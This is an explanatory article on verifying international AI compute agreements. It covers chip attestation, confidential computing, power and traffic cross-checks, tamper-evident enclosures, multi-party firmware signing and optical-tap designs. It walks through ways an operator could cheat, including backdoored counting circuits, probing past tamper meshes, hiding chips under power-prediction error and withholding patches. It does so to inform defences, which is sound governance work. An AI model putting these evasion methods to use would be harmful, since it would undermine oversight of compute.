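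Keeping the key secret matters most, because A could use a copied key to answer B's challenges on another computer. Anyone who can certify keys has the same power, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

A maker, or a government that can compel it, could issue a certificate for a key that no chip contains. Three American companies, AMD, Intel and Nvidia, certify the keys in their own server chips. If A were the United States, a Chinese verifier would be relying on companies under A's jurisdiction.

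The expected value identifies software but does not show what the software does. If the agreed version contains a backdoor, every device that loads it will pass. When the maker supplies the expected values, as Nvidia does for Fleet Intelligence, the verifier also has to trust the maker's software. B can avoid this by compiling the published source code and calculating the hash itself. That works only if the same code always compiles to exactly the same program, which Gloria Z says is still unusual. B must also stop accepting a version's value as soon as someone finds a serious flaw in that version.

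The hash also has to cover everything that affects the software's behaviour. Suppose the counting program reads a settings file that sets how often it records operations. If the hash covers the program but not the file, A can change the file and still pass the check. According to Gloria Z., the security company Trail of Bits stressed omissions of this kind as a source of vulnerabilities when it reviewed WhatsApp's system for private AI processing.

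A dishonest measuring circuit is harder to detect. Suppose a guarantee processor holds the agreed firmware in its main memory and, in a hidden second memory, a version that records only half of all operations. A hidden circuit supplies the agreed version while the chip calculates the hash, then supplies the other version when the processor starts to run its firmware. B receives a report signed with the chip's own key, with a genuine certificate, a fresh random number and the expected hash. If the AI chip then performs 4 million billion billion operations, the processor signs a receipt for 2 million billion billion.

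Infrared images might reveal the extra memory. But an attacker could instead alter the circuit that counts operations without changing the firmware. The device would then report its firmware correctly but give the wrong operation count. Attestation would not protect A from a spying circuit either, since a device containing one would return an equally valid report. Both states need to image sampled chips to support the assumption that the hardware is unaltered.

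### Between one report and the next

Even a chip that reports accurately reports only what it loaded at start-up. Its operator might use a flaw in the running software to change that software later, or restart the device with other firmware between challenges.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to check that the agreed firmware stays in place. The chip could have an irreversible counter that goes up with every clock cycle it runs without properly signed firmware. The parties could install an update that makes it impossible to switch off the signature check at start-up. B could send challenges at random times and require answers before A would have time to reload the agreed firmware. However, this needs a live connection to B, and the flexHEG designers would rather isolate the devices from outside networks. Electricity meters could show whether a device had restarted.

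### Replacing the maker's certificates and reference values

The separate key tables that Petrie and Aarne propose would let B do without the maker's certificates. On the production line, each chip could generate its own secret key and output only the public one. Observers from A and B would each record the public key and the chip's serial number in their own tables. B would accept a report only if its key appeared in B's table.

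If A's table had 100,003 keys and B's had 100,000, B would reject reports signed with the three extra keys until inspectors had found the matching chips. Nvidia already supports a local table of keys for customers who check devices without an internet connection, so the main change would be who compiles it.

A table of public keys cannot show whether somebody has copied one of the matching secret keys. If a chip generates its own key, the factory's staff don't learn it, but whoever designed a backdoored random number source for the chip could still work it out. Gloria Z suggests physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so that nobody has to load one. Petrie and Aarne warn that the chip still has to read the key to use it, and an attacker might intercept it on the wires as it is read.

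A separate problem is that, in most products, the chip accepts any firmware its maker has signed. Baker and colleagues think the parties could revoke the maker's signing key and give the power to approve firmware to a verifier of their choice.

B can calculate the expected value by compiling public code only if the start-up loads nothing else. If it also loads A's private code, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides emulate a compliant start-up together. They would run a software imitation of the device, load the agreed firmware and A's private code into it, and compute the same sequence of hashes as the real chip. Only the final value would leave the computer running the imitation, and B could later compare it with the values A's devices report.

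This requires a computer that keeps A's code secret and calculates the value correctly. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential computing, which itself depends on attestation, but they acknowledge that B would need other reasons to trust the underlying hardware. The parties need only one emulation for each new version, so it can run slowly. They could therefore use a simple, isolated computer that both had inspected, which would be slower but easier to check.

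### Confidential computing on AI chips in 2026

Confidential computing is the most developed commercial use of attestation. It runs a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. Cloud companies sell it to customers who want to hide their data from the provider. For AI work, the protected area on the main processor connects to one on the AI chip. Each produces an attestation report, and the two chips encrypt the data they exchange.

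Leading AI models need thousands of chips, but Nvidia first offered the feature mainly for one chip at a time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the direct links between chips are unencrypted, so protected traffic must go through the main processor. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt those links. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested this on a server with eight B300 chips, which can form protected groups of one, two, four or eight. Two chips in a group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes a second. A group of four started correctly, but a software problem prevented the researchers from running work on it, and another software problem stopped their tests with eight.

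For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran workloads on eight B200 chips. With well-chosen settings, running a finished model was 1 to 3 per cent slower with protection than without it. Training usually took 10 to 13 per cent longer, but 24 per cent longer in one test with a less precise number format. Yin and Wang measured performance losses of 13 to 27 per cent when running models, mostly because ordinary AI software moves data between the main processor and the AI chip in ways that encryption slows down. Changing one setting recovered more than half of the loss in one kind of workload. All four researchers work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and neither study tested whether the protection could withstand an attack.

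Petrie and Aarne guessed that AI developers would normally accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent for a governance device, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. By these guesses, confidential computing is already cheap enough for running models, but using it for training would need high-level political support.

Connecting several servers is harder. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between AI chips in different servers. The data must instead pass through both servers' main processors, over a protected path that carries only about 10 gigabytes a second. A new industry standard for attaching devices securely should remove this detour, but the hardware and software they tested did not yet support it.

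Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reported that the rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. Nvidia makes the same general claim on its product page. A training run on 16,000 chips, like Meta's Llama 3 run, would need at least 223 racks, so the connections between racks would also need protection.

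B would also want evidence about how the AI chips connect to each other. On the B300 server, a program called Fabric Manager sets up the switches that carry traffic between them. Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify the reports from the main processor and the AI chips, but not which version of Fabric Manager is running or what routes it has set. The operator, which would be A in an agreement, controls both, so B would have to trust A's account of them.

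Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that they do, and Asad and Grunseid agree. Yin and Wang state that the chips only block unauthorised access to the memory. The difference matters if A can attach probes to the hardware. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports, Nvidia has published some of the relevant software but keeps most of the system closed.

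### An owner with physical access

Physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 undermined attestation on current server chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. That position is reasonable for a cloud service, where cameras, locked cages and the company's reputation discourage tampering. It is little help to B, because A owns the building and could give its engineers months alone with the chips. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim security against sophisticated physical tampering either.

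The software record is also mixed. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. B should therefore expect more flaws and plan for when one invalidates the reports from a whole generation of chips. The count doesn't show that the approach is hopeless, since it may partly reflect how thoroughly people have looked.

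### Checks from outside the device

B can also look for evidence that does not depend on the device's own report. One method is to run a workload whose operation count B already knows. Multiplying two grids of numbers, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, takes about 2 trillion operations. If A's chip does this a million times, the guarantee processor should record about 2 million trillion operations. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second would finish in about 33 minutes. If the processor recorded half the correct total, B would know that something was wrong.

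Such a test catches faults and careless cheating. It is less likely to catch planned deception, because A runs the test and could first send the device a secret signal to count correctly. B can make this harder by sending tests at unpredictable times and making them look like ordinary work. Tests with known answers are more useful to A, which can run the same calculation on governed and ordinary chips to look for small errors that a saboteur might introduce, though it could still miss a very rare error.

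Gloria Z describes a related test of what is in an AI chip's memory. B asks for a quick calculation that uses all of a model's weights. An H100 can read 60 gigabytes of weights from its memory in about 0.02 seconds, but fetching them over the wider network would take about 0.5 seconds. A late answer suggests that the weights were elsewhere and that the memory may have held an undeclared model.

B can also compare A's reports with separate measurements of electricity use. Suppose a hall has 10,000 AI chips that each draw 1,000 watts when busy and 300 watts when idle. A reports that 6,000 are busy, so the chips should together draw 7.2 megawatts. The table shows how much power A would add by secretly using some of the other 4,000.

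| Chips in secret use | Extra power | Increase over the expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 19% |
| 500 | 0.35 megawatts | 5% |
| 100 | 0.07 megawatts | 1% |

If B can predict the hall's power use to within 5 per cent, it should notice 2,000 hidden chips but not 100. Yet 100 may be enough to reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Gloria Z calculates that 1 per cent of a 10,000-chip data centre could perform that many in roughly 100 days. A could also report that every chip was doing permitted work but use some of them for something else, without changing the total power use. To detect this, B would have to rerun a sample of the declared work, for example with the help of network taps.

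Predicting power is difficult because the same chip can draw different amounts for the same work. In Asad and Grunseid's training tests, the chips drew less power in confidential mode because they spent more time waiting for data. The usual measure of chip utilisation was the same in both modes, although in one test the chips performed 12 per cent fewer operations a second in confidential mode. B would therefore learn little about how much training a chip had done from a report that it was "fully used". Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use as an open research problem.

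Confidential mode also removes some of the instruments B would want. Asad and Grunseid explain that Nvidia disables detailed activity records and restricts precise timers on the chip because a spy could use them to infer protected data. The parties would have to decide which measurements B needs and how coarse they must be to protect A's secrets.

B can also compare A's declared work with the traffic between A's servers. Training a model produces different traffic patterns from running one, so if A declared only that it was running models, it would have to explain traffic that looked like training. Petrie and Aarne argue that independent measurements are most useful together, since A would have to falsify all of them. For example, A might hide extra work by exaggerating how much power its declared work uses, but it would still have to account for the extra traffic. The meters would need checking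 too, but an electricity meter is much simpler than an AI chip, and each side could install its own.

### The main obstacle and the case for starting now

Gloria Z argues that the biggest problem is hardware auditability, or whether outsiders can check how a company designed and made a chip. With attestation, a user no longer has to trust the machine's operator, but must trust the chip's maker instead. If an auditor is sent into the factory, the user must trust the auditor. By contrast, Gloria Z thinks engineers can reduce most software bugs and known attacks through years of testing and repair, and is somewhat encouraged by open security chips such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

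The example of the backdoored processor supports this argument, because no improvement in B's software would have exposed the false report. But even with auditable hardware, a trustworthy report about one protected program does not show that the same machine isn't also running a second, unmonitored one. Gloria Z counts this problem, complete accounting, among those with no settled solution. A guarantee processor on the only path into an AI chip would reduce the problem, but only for chips that have one.

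The main argument for starting with existing products is that companies are already paying to develop tools that verification would need. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company called Tinfoil have built AI services that use trusted execution environments to keep users' data from the company running the service. The app on the user's device checks the service's attestation before sending anything, and Gloria Z notes that a treaty auditor would follow almost the same procedure. Purely cryptographic proofs that a given model produced a given output don't require trusting the hardware, but they slow the computation by several orders of magnitude.

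Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, also favours starting with confidential computing. He cites a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. He thinks the method could work at scale now for commercial models. But he doubts that current versions would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break them, and would not rely on them to protect state secrets.

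Commercial demand may not close that gap. A company selling private AI services gains little from protecting its chips against a government that can take them apart, as Gloria Z acknowledges. Baker and colleagues found that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and often put speed ahead of security. Customers will probably pay for better attestation software and faster encryption long before they pay for a chip design that a rival government can inspect.

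Petrie and Aarne therefore see confidential computing as a temporary tool for rivals to use alongside tamper evidence, outside sensors and national intelligence while engineers develop hardware that both sides can trust. The programs that check workloads could later move to a guarantee processor. The AI chips are harder to replace. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That cost is another reason to put the auditable circuits in a separate device that the parties can add to chips already in use.

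## Keeping a checked device unchanged

Inspection and attestation check a device only at one moment. Party A could open a guarantee processor the day after inspectors approve it, and party B could supply a clean device and later send it firmware with a backdoor. Physical defences make it hard to open a device, or hard to hide that someone opened it. Rules about updates limit the changes anyone can make without opening the device.

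### Seals, meshes and sensors

A seal shows whether someone has opened a lid or a door. An inspector can, for example, cover a server's screws with clear resin full of glitter and photograph it. The flakes settle at random, so anyone who breaks the resin would struggle to reproduce the pattern. Seals are cheap and need no power, but they work only if someone checks them. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. The two think it would be hard, though, to do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's chips.

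A conductive mesh lets a device respond to drilling immediately. The maker embeds a thin metal track in the enclosure's wall, folded back and forth to cover the whole surface, and a small circuit constantly measures the track's electrical resistance. If a drill cuts the track, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the device's keys. If the track is 0.1 millimetres wide with 0.1-millimetre gaps between its folds, any hole 0.3 millimetres across must sever the track, but a probe 0.05 millimetres thick could slip between two folds. Makers can use finer tracks and several layers to make this harder. The circuit needs power at all times, so the device needs a battery.

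*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a newer design that works without continuous power. The enclosure's wall contains a mesh of electrodes whose capacitance, or ability to hold electric charge, differs slightly between enclosures because of small manufacturing variations. This makes the enclosure a physically unclonable function (PUF). At start-up, the device measures the capacitances and derives a key from them, which it needs to decrypt its other secrets. Drilling changes the capacitances, so the device computes the wrong key and cannot decrypt those secrets, even if the attacker drilled while the power was off.

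Temperature changes also alter the capacitances, so the device has to tolerate small differences. Suppose it can correct ten wrong bits in a measurement, and normal temperature changes cause up to six. A drill hole that flips 15 bits destroys the key, but a fine probe that flips three does not. If the designers lowered the tolerance to six bits, they would catch the probe more often, but an unusually hot day could destroy an honest owner's key.

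Petrie and Aarne add that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. They suggest pairing it with active sensors, which can respond in about a millisecond and also detect lasers, radiation, sudden voltage changes and unusual temperatures. O'Gara and colleagues likewise suggest that the device keep probing the enclosure while running.

AI chips are harder to enclose than small security modules because they give off so much heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and air cooling needs holes that an attacker could use. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the holes with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) advises buyers to specify protection within the chip during the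 design phase, because makers cannot add it once the layout has gone to the factory.

### Custody and repair

Any enclosure is more useful if nobody has long unsupervised access to it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras. In the arrangement they consider technically sufficient, every chip is in a monitored building and inspectors initially have continuous physical access. If monitoring leaves doubt about some chips, those chips stay switched off and inspectors keep checking that they are off. As a last resort, the operator cuts power to the whole building. Koopmanschap and Barten did not assess sovereignty, which would probably be a state's main objection to admitting its rival's inspectors permanently.

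Cameras create risks for both sides, since A could replay old footage and B could learn secrets from what they record. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also describes "liveness pings", frequent challenges that a device must answer with its secret key. If a device has to answer every few seconds, A cannot take it to a laboratory for an afternoon without leaving a gap in the record. B could keep the devices off outside networks by putting a simple recorder in the hall and reading it at each visit.

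Some gaps will come from honest repairs, and enclosures that hold more chips will need repair more often. If each chip has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, an enclosure around one chip has the same chance of needing repair, but a rack of 72 chips has a 98 per cent chance of at least one failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a sealed rack can keep working. At this failure rate, about 13 of the 72 chips would fail within four years. Large enclosures are quicker to design because they need not fit closely around a particular chip, but an attacker who opens one can reach every chip inside.

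The parties need a routine for urgent repairs that keeps the device under observation throughout. Representatives of A and B could check the seals, watch the technician open the unit, and lock the faulty part in a store that opens only with keys from both sides. They would then remove the old device's signing key from their tables, register the replacement, and apply new seals. Inspectors could include the stored parts in their random samples.

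### Which agreements need which enclosure

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape notice, from overt ones, who break the rules openly. A tamper-evident enclosure deters a covert adversary because an inspector will find the marks of tampering. It does not stop an overt adversary, such as a state that has decided to leave the agreement and no longer cares what inspectors find. A tamper-responsive enclosure is useful against both.

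| Purpose of the agreement | What the owner might do | Suitable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports of past training | Secretly falsify the counts | Tamper-evident enclosure with regular inspections |
| Keeping chips in storage, switched off | Secretly remove some chips | Seals, cameras and regular counts |
| Limits on future training | Leave openly and remove the controls | Tamper-responsive enclosure that disables the chip |
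| Protecting another party's model weights | Open the device and read its memory | Tamper-responsive enclosure that erases keys and data |

Erasing the keys stops a device from signing false statements, but the AI chip can still compute. To enforce limits on future training, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can remove the controls. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do so. Charged capacitors could send a destructive surge through the chip, or a small amount of nanothermite could burn it. Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could also disable the chip, but designers would have to build them into it. The device could instead encrypt the chip's firmware with the enclosure's key, but a single leaked copy of the firmware might make every disabled chip usable again.

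False alarms then become expensive. Suppose A has 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, every enclosure has ten sensors, and each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of triggering by mistake. False alarms would destroy about 100 chips each year, at a cost of $3 million.

Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with tamper evidence. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data centres would take two to ten person-years, with deployment possible in one to three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also favours tamper-evident assurance, modelled on nuclear inspections, over hardware that nobody can break. Scher and Thiergart consider chips easy to check for tampering if the chips have good tamper evidence from the start. Chips already in data centres would first need a retrofit.

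### What the best certified devices show

FIPS 140 is the US government's security standard for hardware and software that protect cryptographic keys. At the highest of its four levels, a device must detect attempts to penetrate it from any direction and erase its unprotected keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at this level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Little is public about their physical defences, and nobody had publicly broken them. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM model, the 4758, though not necessarily by getting through its enclosure.

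The lack of a public break is weak evidence that states cannot break an enclosure, because a state would keep a successful method secret. Petrie and Aarne judge that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, was not designed with state attackers explicitly in mind, and better protection would take leading firms an estimated 18 months to four years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same range for on-chip metering, so the two estimates may not be independent. It adds four years for widespread deployment.

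For an agreement, the effort needed to defeat each additional device matters more than the effort needed to defeat the first, and Petrie and Aarne find it difficult to estimate. Suppose a state has developed a method that takes a trained team two days per device. It could steal a model from one device in two days. To falsify the counts of 16,000 chips, as many as Meta used for Llama 3, it would need 100 teams working for 320 days in buildings that inspectors visit. If the method took ten minutes per device, the same teams would need about 27 hours. An enclosure that a state can defeat only slowly may therefore be good enough for a limit on large training runs, but it cannot protect a valuable model.

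### When the owner cannot look inside

These enclosures are designed to stop the device's owner from tampering with it. That reassures B, but the enclosures also stop A's engineers from looking for a backdoor.

A's engineers could examine each guarantee processor before the enclosure is closed, watch the assembly and put A's seal next to B's, so that each side could later tell whether anyone had opened the device. This works less well for the AI chip, which Harack and colleagues say is too complex to check fully without destroying it. It also limits A to the inspection methods available at the time. If someone discovers a new kind of trojan three years later, A cannot check for it without opening sealed devices.

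A should therefore be able to choose some devices at random and open them in a laboratory with B's representatives present. Baker and colleagues propose routine inspections of a random sample of enclosures to reassure the verifier, so the same openings could serve both sides. If a device erases its keys when opened, A cannot copy them. But malicious firmware in the same memory might be erased too, leaving only the circuits and the permanent memory as evidence. An enclosure that burned the chip would leave even less evidence. A secret command to disarm the enclosure would preserve the evidence, but anyone who stole the command could disarm every enclosure. For agreements that only require reports, erasing the keys and leaving the circuits intact is safer.

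A also learns how the enclosure works from each opening, and could practise on its samples. B can reduce this risk by keeping the opened devices in joint custody and accounting for every one, but would still have to assume that A learns something each time.

If the enclosure can disable a chip, B might also find a way to use it against A by triggering it in every building at once. To prevent this, designers could build a tamper circuit that takes input only from its own sensors, with no connection from the network, the firmware or the guarantee processor. The circuit would be small enough for both sides to prove and image. Aarne and Petrie want testers to confirm on sampled devices that tampering triggers the disabling mechanism. A should also ask engineers to send the device many kinds of messages and updates and confirm that none of them triggers the mechanism.

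Even then, someone might trigger the sensors from a distance. An intruder who took control of the cooling system could overheat a hall, and a disturbance in the power supply could look like an attack. Wider temperature and voltage limits would reduce this danger but give an attacker inside the building more freedom to tamper. If the agreement only requires reports, a false trigger only has to stop the device from signing until inspectors visit and register a new key.

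Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rival blocs could build the enclosures for each other's chips, since each would have good reason to make them hard to break. Each bloc's chips would then sit inside an enclosure made by its rival, so the parties would also have to deny the rival the access it would need to use a backdoor. Another option is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

### Controlling updates

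Firmware updates can change every device without anyone opening an enclosure. An early flexHEG document, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), proposed that several parties jointly sign the firmware and renew it through periodic updates.

If an update needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, any group with at least *n* − *k* + 1 keys can block it. Suppose A and its ally hold one key each, as do B and its ally, and a neutral state holds a fifth. If *k* is 3, B's bloc and the neutral state can change A's devices without A's consent. If *k* is 4, neither bloc can pass an update even with the neutral state's help, but either can block one. Changing *k* or the list of signatories should require at least as many signatures as any other update. Otherwise, a smaller group could change the rules and then pass any update it liked.

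The signatories also need to know what they are signing. If builds are reproducible, meaning the same code always compiles to the same file, each party can compile the code and compare the file's hash with the others' hashes. No party should sign until its engineers have read the changes and explained any difference between the hashes.

A public log makes it harder to send one country special firmware in secret. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value represents the whole log. To show that the log contains an update, the operator supplies only the hashes along one path. For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, so even an isolated device can check them. A dishonest operator could still show A and B different logs.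 To prevent this, devices could require observers from both sides to sign the value that represents the whole log, and the observers would compare the values they had signed.

Old firmware can be dangerous because its flaws may be widely known. With rollback protection, the device stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and refuses any earlier version. But this does not make anyone install the latest version. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could delay an update until its rivals had installed it, then break the new rules while its rivals were bound by them. Expiry dates, such as the three-month limit mentioned earlier, would shorten the delay. The clock that enforces them must be inside the tamper protection, as the 2024 memo specified, or A could stop it. A device could count the AI chip's clock cycles instead, but A could then leave chips idle to save up running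 time.

Some limits should stay in place through every update, and hardware can impose simple ones even though rules against backdoors are hard to write in software. If the guarantee processor's only outgoing connection could carry just one kilobyte a day, leaking a one-terabyte model through it would take about 2.7 million years, whatever firmware the device was running. A 32-byte key could still leak on the first day, so A would have to keep its own important keys away from the device.

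Aarne and Petrie discuss two broader limits that would protect owners from abuse. A permanent baseline would always allow computation in small clusters, and a "ratchet" would let the rules become looser but never stricter. But the parties might be unable to repair a flaw in the baseline without the owner's cooperation, and a ratchet would prevent them from tightening the rules in response to a newly discovered danger. The permanent part should therefore be as small as possible.

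### An urgent patch that one party will not sign

Suppose A, B and C must all sign every update, and the current firmware expires in 60 days. A researcher discovers that a malformed receipt can reset a device's count of operations to zero. C's engineers write a patch within a week, and all three parties compile it and get the same hash. B and C sign, but A refuses because the patch also changes some network code and A's engineers have had only four days to review it.

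A's caution is reasonable, because a rushed review gives C a good opportunity to insert a backdoor. But A would also refuse if it were already using the flaw to hide training, and B cannot tell which explanation is true.

If the parties do nothing, all their devices will lock on day 60. A could benefit if it had found a way around the controls, because its chips would keep running while its rivals' chips stopped. Aarne and Petrie consider this situation particularly dangerous and suggest letting a smaller number of parties, such as a majority, extend the current version's life. B and C could then extend version 12 for 30 days, which would keep the chips running but leave the flaw in place.

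This creates another opportunity to cheat. Suppose A eventually signs version 13, but two of the parties secretly sign another extension of version 12 and keep using it in some of their data halls. An isolated device cannot detect that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each party's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. If devices accepted only extensions recorded in the public log, the third party could also see that its rivals had signed one.

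During the 30 days, C can remove the network changes and offer the repair alone. If that leaves 12 lines of code, A's engineers can review them quickly or write their own version for B and C to check. Meanwhile, B can no longer rely on A's totals, so it can ask for extra inspections and electricity readings. If A still refuses a short repair without a specific objection, B has more reason to suspect that A is using the flaw, though this isn't proof.

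If the agreement only requires reports, the parties can avoid the deadline by making updates voluntary and requiring only two signatures to approve them. B and C would install version 13, while A could keep version 12 until it was satisfied. Every report would include the version number, so B could discount those from version 12. This would not work for an agreement that limits future training, because A could keep the flawed version and exceed the limit. Parties to such an agreement would have to decide in advance whether a disputed patch should stop everyone's chips or leave the limit unenforced for a while.

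## Doing without a chip that both sides trust

The methods described so far all aim at a device that both states can accept, but some researchers doubt that rivals will ever accept one. Naci Cankaya argues this in the 2026 working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which assumes that a state will distrust any chip made outside its own territory, even after inspecting it.

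Cankaya wants researchers to put much less effort into processors that two rivals would both trust. He would instead have each state use chips it trusts and arrange them so that they check one another. His main reason is that inspectors would have to prove that a chip has no backdoor, while an attacker needs only one change that the inspectors don't know how to find. Parts other than the processor would also need vetting. For example, a device that receives light from a fibre needs a complicated signal processor to turn the light into bits before any proven circuit can handle them. Vetting such parts takes years even when only one country's security agencies have to trust them, and nuclear arms control has produced nothing jointly trusted beyond very simple electronics.

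### Three processors and a vote

The simplest way to do without a chip that both sides trust is to have several chips vote. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from several makers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the results. With three processors, any two that agree can outvote the third. Engineers already use a similar technique, called lock-step, to catch accidental faults in safety-critical electronics.

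Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of controlling each processor, and the three chances are independent. The probability that the attacker controls at least two is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. The probability that the attacker controls at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent.

B cares mostly about the 2.8 per cent, because an attacker must control two of the three processors to win the vote with a false count. A has to worry about the 27.1 per cent, because all three processors read A's data and any one could leak it. Adding processors makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely.

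| Processors | Attacker controls a majority | Attacker controls at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 41.0% |

Petrie and Aarne also warn that extra processors may make sabotage easier. If the AI chip could run only when all three processors agreed, one hostile processor could stop it. Requiring only two of the three to agree prevents this, unless the hostile processor has some other connection to the chip. The circuit that counts the votes must also be trustworthy, but a circuit that only compares bits is small enough to prove correct and scan.

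Splitting a secret among several processors can protect it, which voting can't do. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) describes Myst, a design for cryptographic hardware that stays secure as long as at least one component isn't compromised, even if nobody can tell which. In a simple version, the designers split a signing key into three random numbers that add up to the key, and give one to each processor. With some signature methods, each processor can compute a partial signature, and the partial signatures add up to a valid one without anyone assembling the key. To copy the key, an attacker would then need to control all three processors, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent in the example.

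Myst can even tolerate attackers who control every component between them, provided they don't collude. That suits two rival states quite well. But protecting A's workload this way is much harder than protecting A's signing key, because a processor that checks a workload normally has to read it.

### When the processors share a supplier

The 2.8 per cent figure depends on the three risks being independent. Suppose all three makers buy the same memory controller, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its supplier planted a backdoor in it. If the other risks stay the same, the chance that an attacker controls a majority rises to 7.7 per cent. Adding a fourth or fifth maker that used the same controller could not bring the figure below 5 per cent.

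Chipmakers can share circuit blocks, design software, mask shops and factories, so chips from three brands may be far from independent. Buyers would have to trace each supply chain back to its beginning. Older chip technology would make this easier because more factories can produce it. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, a research design that runs programs across banks of untrusted processors and relies on those processors being physically different, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip.

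Between two rivals, 10 per cent is also the wrong figure for a processor that the other side built. If A makes one processor, B makes another and a neutral company makes the third, A and B will each treat the other's as hostile. The neutral company's processor then decides every disagreement, so A and B again need a third party that both trust. They can avoid this by requiring A's and B's processors to agree. Each side can then rely on the result because its own processor had to confirm it. However, either side can block the result, and B's processor still sees A's data.

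### Chips that the buyer configures

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) makes it harder for a factory to design a backdoor for a particular use, because the factory does not have to know what the chip will do. An FPGA consists mostly of identical logic blocks with switchable connections. The buyer loads a configuration file that turns the blocks into a particular circuit, such as an operation counter.

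Petrie and Aarne see several advantages. Anyone can audit a published configuration. The regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot, because an inspector can compare each block with thousands of neighbours that should look the same. The parties can also choose among many configurations that do the same job with different blocks.

Suppose an FPGA has 100,000 blocks, and the most sensitive part of the counter uses 50 of them. If the parties choose the counter's position at random after manufacture, an attacker who altered one block has a 1 in 2,000 chance of affecting that part. For an even chance, the attacker would have to alter about 1,400 blocks, which would be much easier to find under a microscope. Even if an altered block did fall in the sensitive part, the attacker could not have predicted what the affected bit would mean in that configuration.

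Some of an FPGA's circuitry is fixed, including the parts that load the configuration and send and receive data, and a trojan there could affect every configuration. The software that produces the configuration file could also add unwanted logic, so each side would want to check the file with its own tools. FPGAs therefore make trojans in the reconfigurable circuitry much less effective, but do little against these other attacks.

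### Recording everything and checking a sample

Cankaya's architecture uses chips that only one side trusts and puts simple optical parts between them. It is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" because the two sides' electronics connect only through glass fibre. It would need no newly designed chips, so operators could add it to existing data centres.

Suppose a customer sends a request to a model in one of A's data centres. The request arrives on a fibre that passes through an optical splitter. In the simplest kind, the maker fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that some light crosses from one to the other. The splitter has no electronics, so both states can examine it under a microscope and confirm that it only copies light. One copy of the request goes to the AI chips and the other to a tap that B relies on. Like the interlock, the tap treats the AI chips as a black box.

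The tap calculates a hash for each group of network packets. Its logic is fixed, with no software to attack, and it cannot detect where one message ends and the next begins. It also hashes the model's reply, which comes out on the same link. B receives only the hashes, which reveal nothing useful about the messages.

The tap handles customers' messages in readable form and could leak them, so a second splitter gives A a copy of everything the tap sends. A calculates the same hashes from its own recording of the traffic and checks whether the tap has sent anything else. The tap might still hide a message in the timing of its pulses or in slight changes to the light. To remove such signals, A's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at times that the tap doesn't control.

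A could use that equipment to change the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to B's tap, which checks that the hashes match the ones it sent. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics during the exchange.

A keeps the recorded traffic and a manifest listing, for example, which hashes cover which reply. A cannot alter the recording later, because the altered data would no longer match the hashes B holds.

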